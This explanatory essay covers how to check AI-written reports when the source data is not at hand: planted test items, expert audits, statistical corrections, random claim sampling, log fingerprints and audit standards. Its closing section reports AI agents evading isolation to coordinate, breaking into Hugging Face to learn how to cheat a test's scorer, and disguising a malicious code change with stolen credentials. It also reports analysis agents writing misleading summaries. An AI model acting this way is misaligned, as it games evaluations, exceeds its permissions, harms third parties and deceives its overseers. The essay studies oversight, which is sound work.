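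Planted errors can also look more natural than real ones. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), people thought 164 of 196 faulty programs written by a model were students' work, and rated the model's errors as more plausible than students' errors. But the model mostly made clean, textbook mistakes, while the students' mistakes were more varied. A grader could do well on a test made of planted errors and still miss the messier errors.

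Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, used both planted and real errors to audit a score used to decide whether a system should show or withhold its answers to questions about a database. To test the score's separate checks, they planted errors in right answers, each of a kind that one of the checks was designed to catch. They also tested the whole score on answers that the system had got right or wrong by itself. This second test revealed weaknesses that planted errors alone would not have. The score ranked a right answer above a wrong one only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the system withheld 35.7% of the right answers.

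Venkat and Anjali worry most about valid queries that answer a different question from the one asked. In their example, someone asks how many sites in a state hold a chemical, and the system counts the rows that name the state in the location column. It finds 2, but the true answer is 213, because staff stopped filling in that column years ago. An organiser who plants errors by changing numbers wouldn't produce a mistake like this.

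Natural errors in an incident report may also be more consistent than planted ones. If a model used the wrong time zone, every time in the report would be off by the same amount, and the times would still fit together. If the organiser changes a single time, it may conflict with the others, so a careful reader could catch it without the log. The test would therefore overestimate the graders' sensitivity to consistent errors.

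### Testing experts on reports in their own fields

Huang and colleagues used items with known answers to test how well experts check AI-written research reports. They recruited PhD students who had published in fields such as public health, education and control theory. Each expert wrote six research questions, and AI research tools wrote a report on each. The expert kept the three reports she felt most confident checking and judged about 40 claims in each as supported, contradictory or inconclusive. The sample of claims favoured important ones and ones that an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful.

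About a quarter of the claims were test items with known answers. The experts knew that the batch contained hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them, but not which claims were tests. For the true items, the researchers chose narrow claims with a citation, and a model and then a person confirmed that the citation supported them. For the false items, they altered real sentences to imitate mistakes they had seen research tools make. The table paraphrases three of the false items.

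| Kind of mistake | Original | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting evidence | Guo et al. studied how resistance genes spread, and Forsberg et al. found that some genes move less | The two papers swap findings |
| Analysing it | About one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells | One per 300 |
| Generalising from it | Persistence was among the factors linked to better listening scores | Persistence was the primary factor, and motivation and age had little influence |

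The last two original sentences included a link to the source, but their altered versions, as printed in the paper, do not. If the experts saw them in that form, the missing links could have revealed the answers to some of the items. About a month after the rating, the researchers revealed the items to the experts, who agreed with 99.3% of the intended answers.

Working alone, the experts judged only 60.8% of the items correctly, although they reported high confidence. The published test set has 143 known-answer items, 120 of them false, so 60.8% corresponds to 87 correct verdicts. If each expert kept three reports, the 15 reports in the test set came from five people, a small sample for judging experts in general.

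Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, a post by members of the team, explains that the experts had to find the evidence themselves. The questions had to be answerable from public papers, datasets and official reports. The researchers don't list the tools that the experts could use when working alone, but the experts must have had at least the public-records level of access, and could in principle find the same papers that the research tools had used. A grader with only an incident report would have much less evidence.

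### The audit procedure and the checking agents

The same experts then took part in a procedure called Audit-then-Score. A checking agent judges every claim and, where it disagrees with the current verdict, submits its own with evidence and reasons. The expert accepts the change if the agent's case is stronger than the reasons for the current verdict. The revised verdicts become the starting point for the next round. Huang and colleagues count four rounds in the preprint, but their published abstract makes it clearer that three audits followed the unaided round.

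| Round | Agent whose challenges the experts judged | Accuracy on known-answer items |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | None | 60.8% |
| Audit 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% |
| Audit 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | About 86% |
| Audit 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% |

The audits were also quicker than the original checking. All three together took about a third of the experts' total time, partly because fewer claims were in dispute each time.

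Huang and colleagues built DeepFact-Eval themselves. The agent reads the whole report to understand the claim, plans several searches and summarises the documents it finds. It then asks follow-up questions about details the summaries left out, and searches again if there still isn't enough evidence. With GPT-4.1, it matched the final expert verdicts on 83.4% of the test claims, compared with 69.1% for the best earlier research agent and 58.5% for the best traditional fact-checker. About 60% of the claims were supported, so always answering "supported" would have been slightly more accurate than the traditional fact-checker.

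DeepFact-Eval's score may be too high, because the final verdicts include changes that it proposed and the experts accepted. The researchers recognise that a benchmark can drift towards the style of the agents that revise it, and they plan to have experts check it again after enough changes. DeepFact-Eval cost $1.16 per claim, or about $460 for a 400-claim report. Checking ten related claims at a time reduced this to $0.21 per claim, with 76.3% accuracy.

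### Always answering "unsupported"

The researchers aimed for four unsupported known-answer items to every supported one, and the test set ended up slightly more lopsided, with 120 unsupported and 23 supported. If "contradictory" and "inconclusive" both count as "unsupported", someone who answered "unsupported" every time would get 84% of the items right. That is far more accurate than the unaided experts, more accurate than the experts after the first audit, and almost as accurate as the experts after the second.

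Whether this comparison is fair depends on how the researchers scored the experts. They merged the two labels when scoring the checking agents but don't say whether they did the same for the experts. They probably did, since they describe the items simply as supported or unsupported. If they didn't, an expert who noticed a planted error but chose the wrong label of the two would have been marked wrong, and 60.8% would understate how many errors the experts noticed.

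Even if the labels were merged, the experts weren't worse than useless, because always answering "unsupported" rejects every true claim and reveals nothing about the report. Overall accuracy is a poor measure when most items are false, since it mainly rewards graders for flagging a lot. Only 27% of the claims the researchers hadn't altered were unsupported, so an expert would have had good reason to lean towards "supported".

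The experts' sensitivity and specificity would show whether their grades were right, but the paper reports neither. If the labels were merged, the totals still limit the possible values of both.

| | Unaided | After the last audit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, of 143 | 87 | 130 |
| False items caught, of 120 | 64 to 87 (53% to 73%) | 107 to 120 (89% to 100%) |
| True items passed, of 23 | 0 to 23 | 10 to 23 (43% to 100%) |

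The unaided experts therefore missed at least 33 of the 120 planted errors, and perhaps as many as 56. The audits clearly helped them catch more, but these totals don't show whether the experts also became better at accepting true claims.

### Why the experts improved

The experts may have improved because they judged better, because they had better evidence, or because they saw the same claims again. The paper breaks down the first audit by whether the expert and the agent were right beforehand. Its percentages correspond to these counts:

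| Before the audit | Items | Right after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 64 |
| Expert wrong, agent right | 40 | 32 |
| Expert right, agent wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |

The experts did more than copy the agent, since they gave 115 correct answers and adopting its verdict every time would have given them 104. When only the expert or only the agent had been right, the expert ended up with the right verdict 51 times out of 63. This is good evidence that the experts could judge between two cases, but it doesn't show that their judgement improved, because the unaided round was a different task. Amazon Science points out that experts working unaided have to find and interpret the evidence themselves, while auditors can compare two concrete cases.

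Better evidence probably explains most of the gain. Accuracy rose with each stronger agent, and none of the 16 items that both had got wrong improved. Huang and colleagues also had agents audit one another. A weak agent auditing a strong one did about as well as a strong one auditing a weak one. They concluded that the available evidence limited the auditors more than their skill at weighing it did.

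Repeated exposure may also have contributed to the 30-point gain. The same experts reviewed the same claims in later rounds, and no comparison group reviewed them again without an agent's help. Such a group would show how much of the gain came from having more time to think.

To get a similar benefit for the incident report, the organisation would have to let the checking agent read the log and show the grader the relevant lines.

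### Correcting the number of flags

Once an organisation has measured its graders' sensitivity and specificity, it can estimate how many claims in a report are false. The number of flags alone is a poor estimate, because graders miss some false claims and flag some true ones.

Let *b* be the true share of false claims, *s* the sensitivity and *t* the specificity. Graders flag a share *s* of the false claims and a share 1 − *t* of the true ones, so the share of all claims they flag is

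*p* = *b s* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *t*).

Solving for *b* gives

*b* = (*p* + *t* − 1) / (*s* + *t* − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for model graders.

Suppose graders flag 60 of the 400 claims in the invented incident report, with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.9. The flagged share is 0.15, so *b* is (0.15 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.6 + 0.9 − 1), or 0.10, which means about 40 claims are false. On average, graders would flag 24 of those false claims and miss 16, and they would also flag 36 true claims. The formula estimates how many claims are false but doesn't identify them. If all 400 claims were true, graders would still flag about 40.

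A small change in specificity can greatly change the estimate. Suppose the organisation measured specificity with 20 true items. The next table shows how the estimate for the same 60 flags depends on how many of those items the graders passed.

| True items passed, of 20 | Specificity | Estimated false claims in the report |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 18 | 0.90 | 40 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 73 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 100 |

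The verdict on a single test item can therefore determine whether a report appears to have no false claims or 40. An organisation that expects few errors should use many more true items than false ones, the opposite of the mix in DeepFact.

Published uses of the formula run into the same problem. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested whether a model grader could tell if recommended products were in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the specificity was estimated from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had a firmer basis because it used more examples. GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs of reviewers' comments and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs. The researchers also repeated the calculation 10,000 times with slightly different values to see how much the estimate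 changed.

The formula can't reveal any errors if the grader flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a model grader flagged nothing in a batch of an AI agent's work, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in it. The corrected rate was zero or less, whatever the specificity. The paper also warns against combining figures for different units. An organisation that measures sensitivity on single claims can't apply the result to flags on whole paragraphs.

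The formula also breaks down for graders who can't tell true claims from false ones. Such graders flag both at the same rate, so the formula's denominator, *s* + *t* − 1, is zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the estimate becomes unstable when this denominator is small. For the models that Kumar and colleagues tested without the source documents, it was only 0.13 to 0.17, so each extra flag would add six to eight false claims to the estimate.

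All of this assumes that graders perform the same on the report as they did on the test. If the planted errors were easier to spot than the report's own errors, the measured sensitivity is too high and the estimate of false claims is too low.

A good estimate of the overall rate doesn't mean that individual verdicts are reliable. The model grader in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* made 24 errors, 8 in one direction and 16 in the other. Most of them cancelled out, so its overall rate was off by only 4 percentage points.

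### Estimating accuracy from patterns of agreement

Sometimes nobody available has the source data needed to prepare known-answer items. Two older statistical methods are meant to estimate graders' errors from their verdicts alone.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed theirs for patient records, where several people may record different answers and the true one is unknown. Applied to a list of claims, the method works like this:

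1. Start with a guess at which claims are false, such as the majority verdict.
2. Treat that guess as the truth and calculate each grader's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Recalculate the probability that each claim is false, giving more weight to the graders who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

One way to combine graders' judgments is to gradually give less weight to a careless grader who often disagrees with everyone else. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a guide to using models as annotators, recommends this method over majority voting when graders make different kinds of mistakes.

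With pass-or-flag verdicts and no other information, the method needs at least three graders. Two graders can produce four combinations of verdicts, whose shares add up to 1, so the data provide three independent numbers for five unknowns. The unknowns are the share of false claims and each grader's sensitivity and specificity. Three graders provide seven independent numbers for seven unknowns. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used only two model graders, but it also used 400 human labels as the method's starting point.

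The data would also fit equally well if every "true" became "false" and the graders' error rates changed to match. The user therefore has to assume that the graders are mostly better than guessing. The procedure can settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so the result may depend on the starting guess.

The most important assumption is that graders make their mistakes independently. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) defines this as graders' answers being independent of one another given the true answer. If graders share a bias, the method gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

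Suppose three graders have only the text of the incident report, which contains 40 false claims. Sixty claims sound odd, but only 12 of those are false. Each grader independently flags 90% of the odd-sounding claims and 5% of the rest. The table shows what the method would estimate, on average.

| | Estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 60 | 40 |
| Sensitivity of each grader | 90% | 30.5% |
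| Specificity of each grader | 95% | 84% |

The method has identified odd-sounding claims, because that category best explains the graders' agreement. The verdicts alone don't show that these differ from false claims. Including a few claims already known to be true or false would reveal the difference, because the graders would miss most of the false ones that sounded ordinary.

Even graders without a shared bias tend to make mistakes on the same difficult claims, and the original model ignores differences in difficulty. An extension called GLAD sets the chance of a correct verdict at

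1 / (1 + *e*^(−*αβ*))

where *α* is the grader's ability and *β* is how easy the claim is. When *β* is close to zero, every grader is close to guessing. This is more realistic, but GLAD still infers the truth from the verdicts, so it can't correct a bias that all the graders share.

### Estimating missed errors from two graders' finds

Capture–recapture estimates how many errors two graders both missed. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) credits the method to Petersen, who devised it in 1896 to count fish migrating into a Danish fjord, and to Lincoln, who devised it independently in 1930 to count waterfowl. Biologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and later catch a second group. If half the second group have marks, the first group was probably about half the population. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that people have also used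 the method to estimate the number of software faults.

If one grader finds *n₁* errors, another finds *n₂*, and *m* of these are the same, the estimated total is

*n₁ n₂* / *m*.

Suppose one grader finds 30 errors in the incident report, another finds 24, and 18 of these errors were found by both. The second grader found 18 of the first grader's 30, or 60%. If she also found 60% of all the errors, the report contains 24 / 0.6, or 40. Together they found 36, so they missed about four.

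The method assumes that every flagged claim is false, which graders without the source data can't guarantee. Take two independent graders with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.9, and a report with 40 false claims and 360 true ones. Each grader would flag about 60 claims, and about 18 claims would be flagged by both. The formula would then give 60 × 60 / 18, or 200 false claims. To correct this, someone with the log would have to check the 102 claims that at least one grader flagged and remove the false alarms.

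Both graders must also read the same claims. In the second screening for a literature review, *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), only one person read each record, so the researchers could not estimate from the screening itself what they had missed. They had a different reader recheck 122 of the 591 papers they had excluded, and she found seven that belonged in the review. Graders who divide the 400 claims between them to save time could not estimate what they had missed either.

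The formula also assumes that the graders work independently and that all errors are equally easy to find. Suppose that 20 of the 40 false claims are easy, with each grader having a 90% chance of finding each one, and the other 20 are hard, with a 10% chance. Each grader would find about 20 errors, and both would find about 16 of the same ones. The formula would estimate a total of about 24 errors, almost exactly the number the graders had found between them. They would conclude that they had found nearly all the errors, but they would have missed about 16.

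The estimate will be too high if graders look for different things. If one checks the numbers and the other checks the references, they will find few of the same errors. If they find none of the same errors, the formula has no answer. Webster and Kemp show that widely used versions of the estimate are often too low even when its assumptions hold, so it is safest to treat the result as rough when the graders find only a few of the same errors.

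The method could also help estimate omissions if the organisation has two reports on the same log. Suppose one mentions 20 important events and the other 18, with 15 in common. The formula gives an estimate of about 24 important events in the log, which would mean that about one is missing from both reports. But if both models tend to leave out muted alerts, the alert at 02:13 will be missing from both reports and from the estimate.

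## Asking for a small sample of the data

A company that refuses to hand over its full log may still agree to show the records behind a few dozen claims. A grader can usually use those records to estimate how many of the report's claims are wrong, as long as the company doesn't choose which claims are checked.

### Drawing the sample

For the invented incident report, the grader could propose this procedure:

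1. The company finishes the report and gives her the final text.
2. She numbers all 400 claims.
3. She draws 30 numbers at random and sends them to the company.
4. Within a day, the company shows her the log entries behind each of the 30 claims, with five minutes of the log on either side.
5. She marks each claim as matching the log, conflicting with it or not shown.

The order matters because a company that learned the 30 numbers before finishing the report could correct those claims and leave the other 370 alone. If the company picked the claims itself, the sample couldn't be used to estimate the error rate, because even a report with 120 false claims has 280 true ones, and the company could choose all 30 from those.

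The sample can be biased even if no one intends to deceive. An employee looking for examples will tend to choose claims whose records are easy to find, and the author model probably had the least trouble with those too. For the same reason, the author model shouldn't choose the claims. A grader who picks claims because they look odd may well find more errors, but she can't infer the error rate of the whole report from them.

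The company may worry that the grader will target embarrassing records. To prevent this, both sides can agree to select the sample using numbers generated from something neither controls, such as a public lottery held after the company has delivered the report.

They also need a rule for refusals. Suppose the company shows the records for 27 of the 30 claims, which all turn out to be correct, and withholds the records for the other three as confidential. If the grader ignores those three claims, her upper limit on the error rate (explained below) is 10.5%. If she counts them as false, the limit is 23.9%. Ignoring them would let the company easily hide errors by calling the records confidential.

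*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, recommends that auditors "make adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without adequate justification. It cites ISA 705, a somewhat milder international standard for financial auditors. Under that standard, an auditor who can't get enough evidence qualifies her opinion or, if the gap could affect the accounts as a whole, declines to give one. A grader can report both limits and let readers decide how much to hold the refusal against the company.

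The reader should draw the sample only once. If 10% of the claims are false, a random sample of 30 has a 4% chance of containing no false claims. But a company that could reject bad samples and ask for new ones would have about a 50% chance of getting a sample with no false claims within 16 draws.

### What 30 correct claims show

If a share *b* of the claims is false, the chance that 30 random claims are all true is about (1 − *b*)^30. The 95% upper limit is the value of *b* at which that chance falls to 5%:

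*b* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%.

Any higher error rate would produce a clean sample less than one time in 20. If the grader finds two false claims, the limit is about 19.5%, the error rate at which she would have a 5% chance of finding two or fewer. The table gives the limits for other samples.

| Claims checked | None wrong | 1 wrong | 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% | 19.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 10.1% |
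| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 3.1% | 4.1% |

When no checked claims are wrong, the upper limit on the share of false claims is roughly 3 divided by the number checked, so halving the limit means checking twice as many claims. The formula sets the limit slightly too high for a report of limited length. In a report of 400 claims, a limit of 9.5% would be 38 false claims, while an exact calculation for checking 30 different claims out of 400 gives a limit of 36.

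A sample of 30 claims with no errors therefore can't show that a report is nearly error-free, but it can rule out a very bad one. If 2% of the 400 claims were false, the sample would contain no errors about half the time. If 30% were false, the chance of that would be about one in 70,000. The sample gives the grader the base rate that the text couldn't, which makes clues in the text more useful.

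The calculation assumes that every claim on the list was equally likely to be selected. Errors don't have to be independent, because the randomness comes from the draw. But clustered errors make the sample less informative if the grader draws whole paragraphs to save time. Suppose she draws three paragraphs of ten claims each, and the correlation between errors in the same paragraph is 0.3. By the standard survey formula, her 30 claims give as much information as 30 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 8, claims drawn individually. Even if all 30 are correct, the upper limit on the error rate is then roughly 31%.

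It also assumes that she judges each claim correctly from its record. Annotators in the basketball study by Thomson and colleagues found about 85% of the known errors. If she finds errors at the same rate, the limit after a clean sample rises from 9.5% to about 11%. Finally, the records must be genuine, which the draw doesn't guarantee.

### Claims the conclusion depends on

Random sampling gives equal weight to a wrong completion time and an invented retry. Each claim in the incident report has a 7.5% chance of being among the 30 sampled. If the conclusion depends on three claims, the sample has a 79% chance of including none of them.

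The grader should therefore also ask for the records behind every claim that would change the report's conclusion if it were false. If the report concludes that the agent behaved responsibly, she would check whether the agent retried three times before the deletion, why it made the deletion, and whether any records were lost. Financial auditors do something similar when they examine the largest transactions individually and sample the rest. She should report these results separately from those of the random sample, because she chose these claims for their importance and they may be more or less reliable than the others.

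Some of these claims, such as those about the agent's motive, can't be checked from the log alone. Even when every claim is true, the conclusion may not follow. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for an audit that is right about the part it examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. For example, auditors might correctly find that a company's main public model is well controlled when no one has examined a riskier internal version with wider permissions.

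The random sample and the separate check both start from claims in the report, so neither is designed to find omissions. The muted alert, for example, has no claim number. The grader might still see it by luck, because it comes a minute before the failure and she asked for the surrounding minutes. She could also sample the log itself, but if the alert is one line among 5,000, then 100 random lines have only a 2% chance of including it. Asking for every entry of a certain kind, such as all changes to alerts and permissions, would be better.

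Brundage and colleagues recommend detecting withheld information by methods including randomly sampling logs, comparing public documents with private ones, and giving whistleblowers protected channels. They still consider it very difficult to establish that an auditor has received everything important. As one example of a small change with large consequences, they cite disabling a safety feature, which is much like muting an alert.

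### Pointers, quotations, queries and fingerprints

Checking 30 claims can take days if someone has to search a long log for each one. An author model can make the job much quicker by including its evidence when it writes the report.

| What the report includes | What a grader can check | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| A pointer to the exact record, such as "log, lines 4,102 to 4,118" | Whether those lines support the claim, once the company shows them | Whether other lines contradict it |
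| A quotation with the lines around it | Whether the quoted words support the claim | Whether the quotation is genuine and the log has nothing else that matters |
| The queries the author model ran | How it reached a count, and which parts of the log it searched | Whether the query was a good one |
| A fingerprint of the log file | Whether the file has changed since someone made the fingerprint | Whether the file was true and complete at that time |

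Queries are most useful for counts and for claims that something never happened, because no single line can prove either. But rerunning a query also repeats any mistake in it. If the author model counted deleted files by searching for "delete", and the system records some deletions as "unlink", anyone who runs the same search will get the same wrong number. A grader who can read the query might notice that it misses those deletions.

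A fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the string, and with a modern method, nobody knows how to make a second file with the same fingerprint. The company should give the fingerprint to the grader or another outsider before the draw. Otherwise it could edit the log and compute a new fingerprint.

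A match shows only that the log has not changed since the fingerprint was made. Suppose Log B is the real one and an employee adds three retries to it at 08:00. A fingerprint made at 09:00 will match the edited log. A system that fingerprints each entry as it writes it, and sends the fingerprints elsewhere, leaves much less opportunity for undetected edits.

Checking the fingerprint of a whole file requires the whole file, which the grader doesn't have. A Merkle tree solves this problem. The company fingerprints every line, then fingerprints the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one fingerprint is left. To confirm that a line belongs to a log of 5,000 lines, the grader needs only that line, its position, the final fingerprint and up to 13 other fingerprints. The company should add a random string to each line before fingerprinting it, so that nobody can work out a short hidden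 line by trying likely wordings.

Other cryptographic methods could reveal even less. Brundage and colleagues describe zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a company prove a statement about private data without showing the data. They say the proofs need to become much more efficient before companies can use them at scale.

### What current proposals ask auditors and developers to disclose

Governments and AI developers have begun to set out how outside checks should work. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), a network of nine countries and the European Union, calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that such assessments may help confirm safety claims "in appropriate contexts". UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, summarises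 a proposal from its Canadian counterpart that evaluators explain their aims and methods openly but withhold dangerous details.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more specific list for audits of AI models. An audit card explains the auditors' choices, assumptions and limitations, and covers six subjects: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The questions on access include which documents the auditors received, what was off limits, how much time they had and whether it was enough.

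Few published reports answer these questions. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 and found that only seven gave any details of the auditors' access and resources, and none did so comprehensively. Three covered how the developer selected the auditors, conflicts of interest or contract terms. Of 21 laws, guidelines and company policies, only two called for disclosure of access, and neither was among the six company policies. The scores measure whether a report disclosed something, so a report could earn full marks for review by stating that nobody had reviewed the work. Staufer and colleagues also acknowledge that readers may be unable to verify what an audit card discloses.

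McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, go into more detail about results. Their standard has 28 criteria for how developers report tests of whether a model has dangerous chemical or biological knowledge. Developers have to put the information in the report itself, which helps a reader who has nothing else. Several of the criteria would suit a sample of claims just as well:

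- how many items the test used and, if it used only some of a longer test, how the evaluators chose them
- the statistical uncertainty, including the confidence level of any interval
- what result would have changed the conclusion, and whether the evaluators had registered this beforehand

McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can meet all 28 criteria even if the tests it describes are badly flawed, because the standard covers only the reporting. They illustrate good practice with an invented example in which experts check a random 10% of a model grader's work, 192 responses out of 1,920, and report no egregious errors. By the same arithmetic as before, up to 28 of the 1,920 responses could still contain one.

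If a developer can't safely publish a detail, STREAM lets it show the detail to an independent party, such as a government institute, and print that party's statement in the report. The same arrangement could work for the incident report. The grader would draw the 30 claims, and someone the company trusts would check them against the records and tell her which match. She would have to trust that person's competence and independence, but not the company's choice of evidence.

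Using a model as the go-between would be riskier. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise information too sensitive for a company to share directly. An auditor who relied on such a summary would have a model-written report and no source data, as the grader did at first.

### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much confidence an audit justifies. Each level requires more access than the one before.

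| Level | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | The model through its programming interface, and a little internal information | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Samples of training and testing logs, internal records and staff interviews | Problems outside the samples, and long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
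| 3, high | All models, detailed logs and any process or decision they choose | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, hardware and sites they can inspect at short notice | Completely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 they considered only the first level achievable immediately. They recommend it as a minimum for the most capable AI systems, and the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They describe the cost figures as very uncertain.

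A grader with 30 random claims and the records behind them is somewhat like a level 2 auditor, though she is checking one report rather than a company. Level 2 auditors assume that the areas they sample are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. Drawing the claims at random lets the grader replace the first assumption with a calculated limit, but she still has to assume that the company hasn't altered the records.

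Financial auditing already links the strength of an opinion to the evidence behind it. Brundage and colleagues note that accountants distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance. For limited assurance, they mostly question managers and look for figures that don't make sense. They then typically state that nothing has come to their attention to suggest the accounts are wrong. For reasonable assurance, they test much more, including by checking individual transactions against documents, and can then give a positive opinion that the accounts are fair. Even then, they don't examine every transaction or promise that there are no errors.

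### Wording the verdict

A grader who had only the incident report could truthfully write that nothing had come to her attention to suggest it was wrong. Many readers would take this to mean that she had checked the facts. A clearer verdict would be:

> We had only the text of the report. Its dates and totals are consistent with one another. We could not compare any of its 400 claims with the log, so we can't say whether they are accurate.

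With a sample, she can say more. Suppose she finds two false claims among the 30, and the log confirms the retries:

> We checked the final version of the report, which contains 400 claims. The company did not give us the full log, but it showed us the entries for all 30 claims that we drew at random. Twenty-eight matched and two did not. At 95% confidence, no more than 19.5% of the report's claims fail to match the log. We also checked three claims on which the conclusion depends. The log confirms that the agent retried the migration three times before deleting anything, but it does not show why the agent deleted the files. It shows no missing customer records, but we could not check the database. We did not search for important events that the report leaves out, and we did not verify that the log is genuine and complete.

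This wording makes clear that the grader judged faithfulness to the log, so the 19.5% is not a limit on errors about the real world. Shortening the result to "93% accurate" would be misleading, because that is the share of correct claims in the sample, and the share in the whole report could be quite different. The usual two-sided 95% interval for the error rate is 0.8% to 22%. Its upper end is higher than 19.5% because it divides the 5% risk of error between the two ends.

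The verdict should also identify the version the grader checked, ideally with a fingerprint of the report. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions their conclusions depend on, and to withdraw or downgrade those conclusions when the conditions change. If the company corrects the two false claims and republishes, the 19.5% limit still applies only to the old version. The grader can confirm the corrections, but she needs to draw a new sample from the revised report to give a limit for it.

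## Model-written audit and incident reports in AI safety

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three outside researchers investigated how the agents had behaved. They relied heavily on reports that other AI agents wrote, so they faced many of the same problems as the reader of the invented incident report. The reports they read were based on far more data.

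Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It explains that OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI can exploit known flaws in software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, so that they could cheat it.

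### More text than people can read

The three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and a copy of the agents' message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. Transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens. At 250 words a minute, a transcript of 3 million tokens, or a little over 2 million words, would take about 150 hours to read. If all 1,300 were that long, one person would need nearly a hundred years of full-time work to read them.

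They therefore gave most of the reading to analysis agents, which are models that search source data with tools and write up what they find. These were mostly copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and they often managed further copies. The work used roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Reading a thousand pages at three minutes each takes 50 hours, not including the time needed to check the claims.

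### Two readers without the data

In this kind of investigation, two readers must judge a report without having read the data behind it. One is the investigator, who can open any transcript but depends on an analysis agent's write-up to know which passages matter. The other is a member of the public, who has only the published report.

Much of the evidence in the published report went through four steps, and something could drop out at each.

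| Step | Who or what did it | What later readers may not see |
|---|---|---|
| Search | GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts in portions and listed entries that showed a given behaviour, with an explanation and a rating from 1 to 5 | Anything it failed to list |
| Analysis | An analysis agent read the top-rated entries and a random selection of others, then wrote up its conclusions | Entries it didn't read or mention |
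| Human review | The three researchers read the write-ups and looked up some of the passages | Write-ups they had no time to read |
| Redaction | OpenAI removed information it considered confidential | Some details, and the exact wording of many quotations |

The researchers ran 12 of these searches over the full set of transcripts, each for a different behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents. They had little time to use the results of three, which covered large joint projects, team structures and evading security checks. They read the results of a fourth quickly.

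They tried to check the agents' work by hand, but found it hard because short passages made little sense without the surrounding text. An analysis agent had picked out most of the passages they read. The rest were chosen at random or suggested by OpenAI's researchers. Checks like these can expose errors, but without a random sample of claims they can't give an error rate for the thousand pages.

In a post on X, Greenblatt half-jokingly called the project a "slop-vestigation". He wrote that the analysis agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The team checked the most important claims by hand as well as it could, and told the agents to present their arguments and evidence clearly enough for a person to follow. Each agent could read only a tiny fraction of the data, so an agent at the top of a chain also relied on other agents' write-ups.

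### What the analysis agents got wrong

Wijk and colleagues give three reasons to be cautious about their own findings: the analysis agents may have made errors that nobody caught, the agents' biases probably influenced the researchers' impressions, and the agents could have been deceptive.

The errors the researchers caught suggest what the undetected ones might look like. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early version of a chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. A chart can look complete even when data is missing. Another agent compared two sets of transcripts and reported several differences that didn't exist. When the researchers told an agent to look for anything interesting, many of its claims did not hold up, although it found some real conflicts between agents.

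In the best example of bias, one of the attacking agents had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that this behaviour was malicious and deceptive, and the researchers call the write-up substantially misleading. It may still have contained no false statements, so a grader who checked each claim separately against the transcript might have passed them all.

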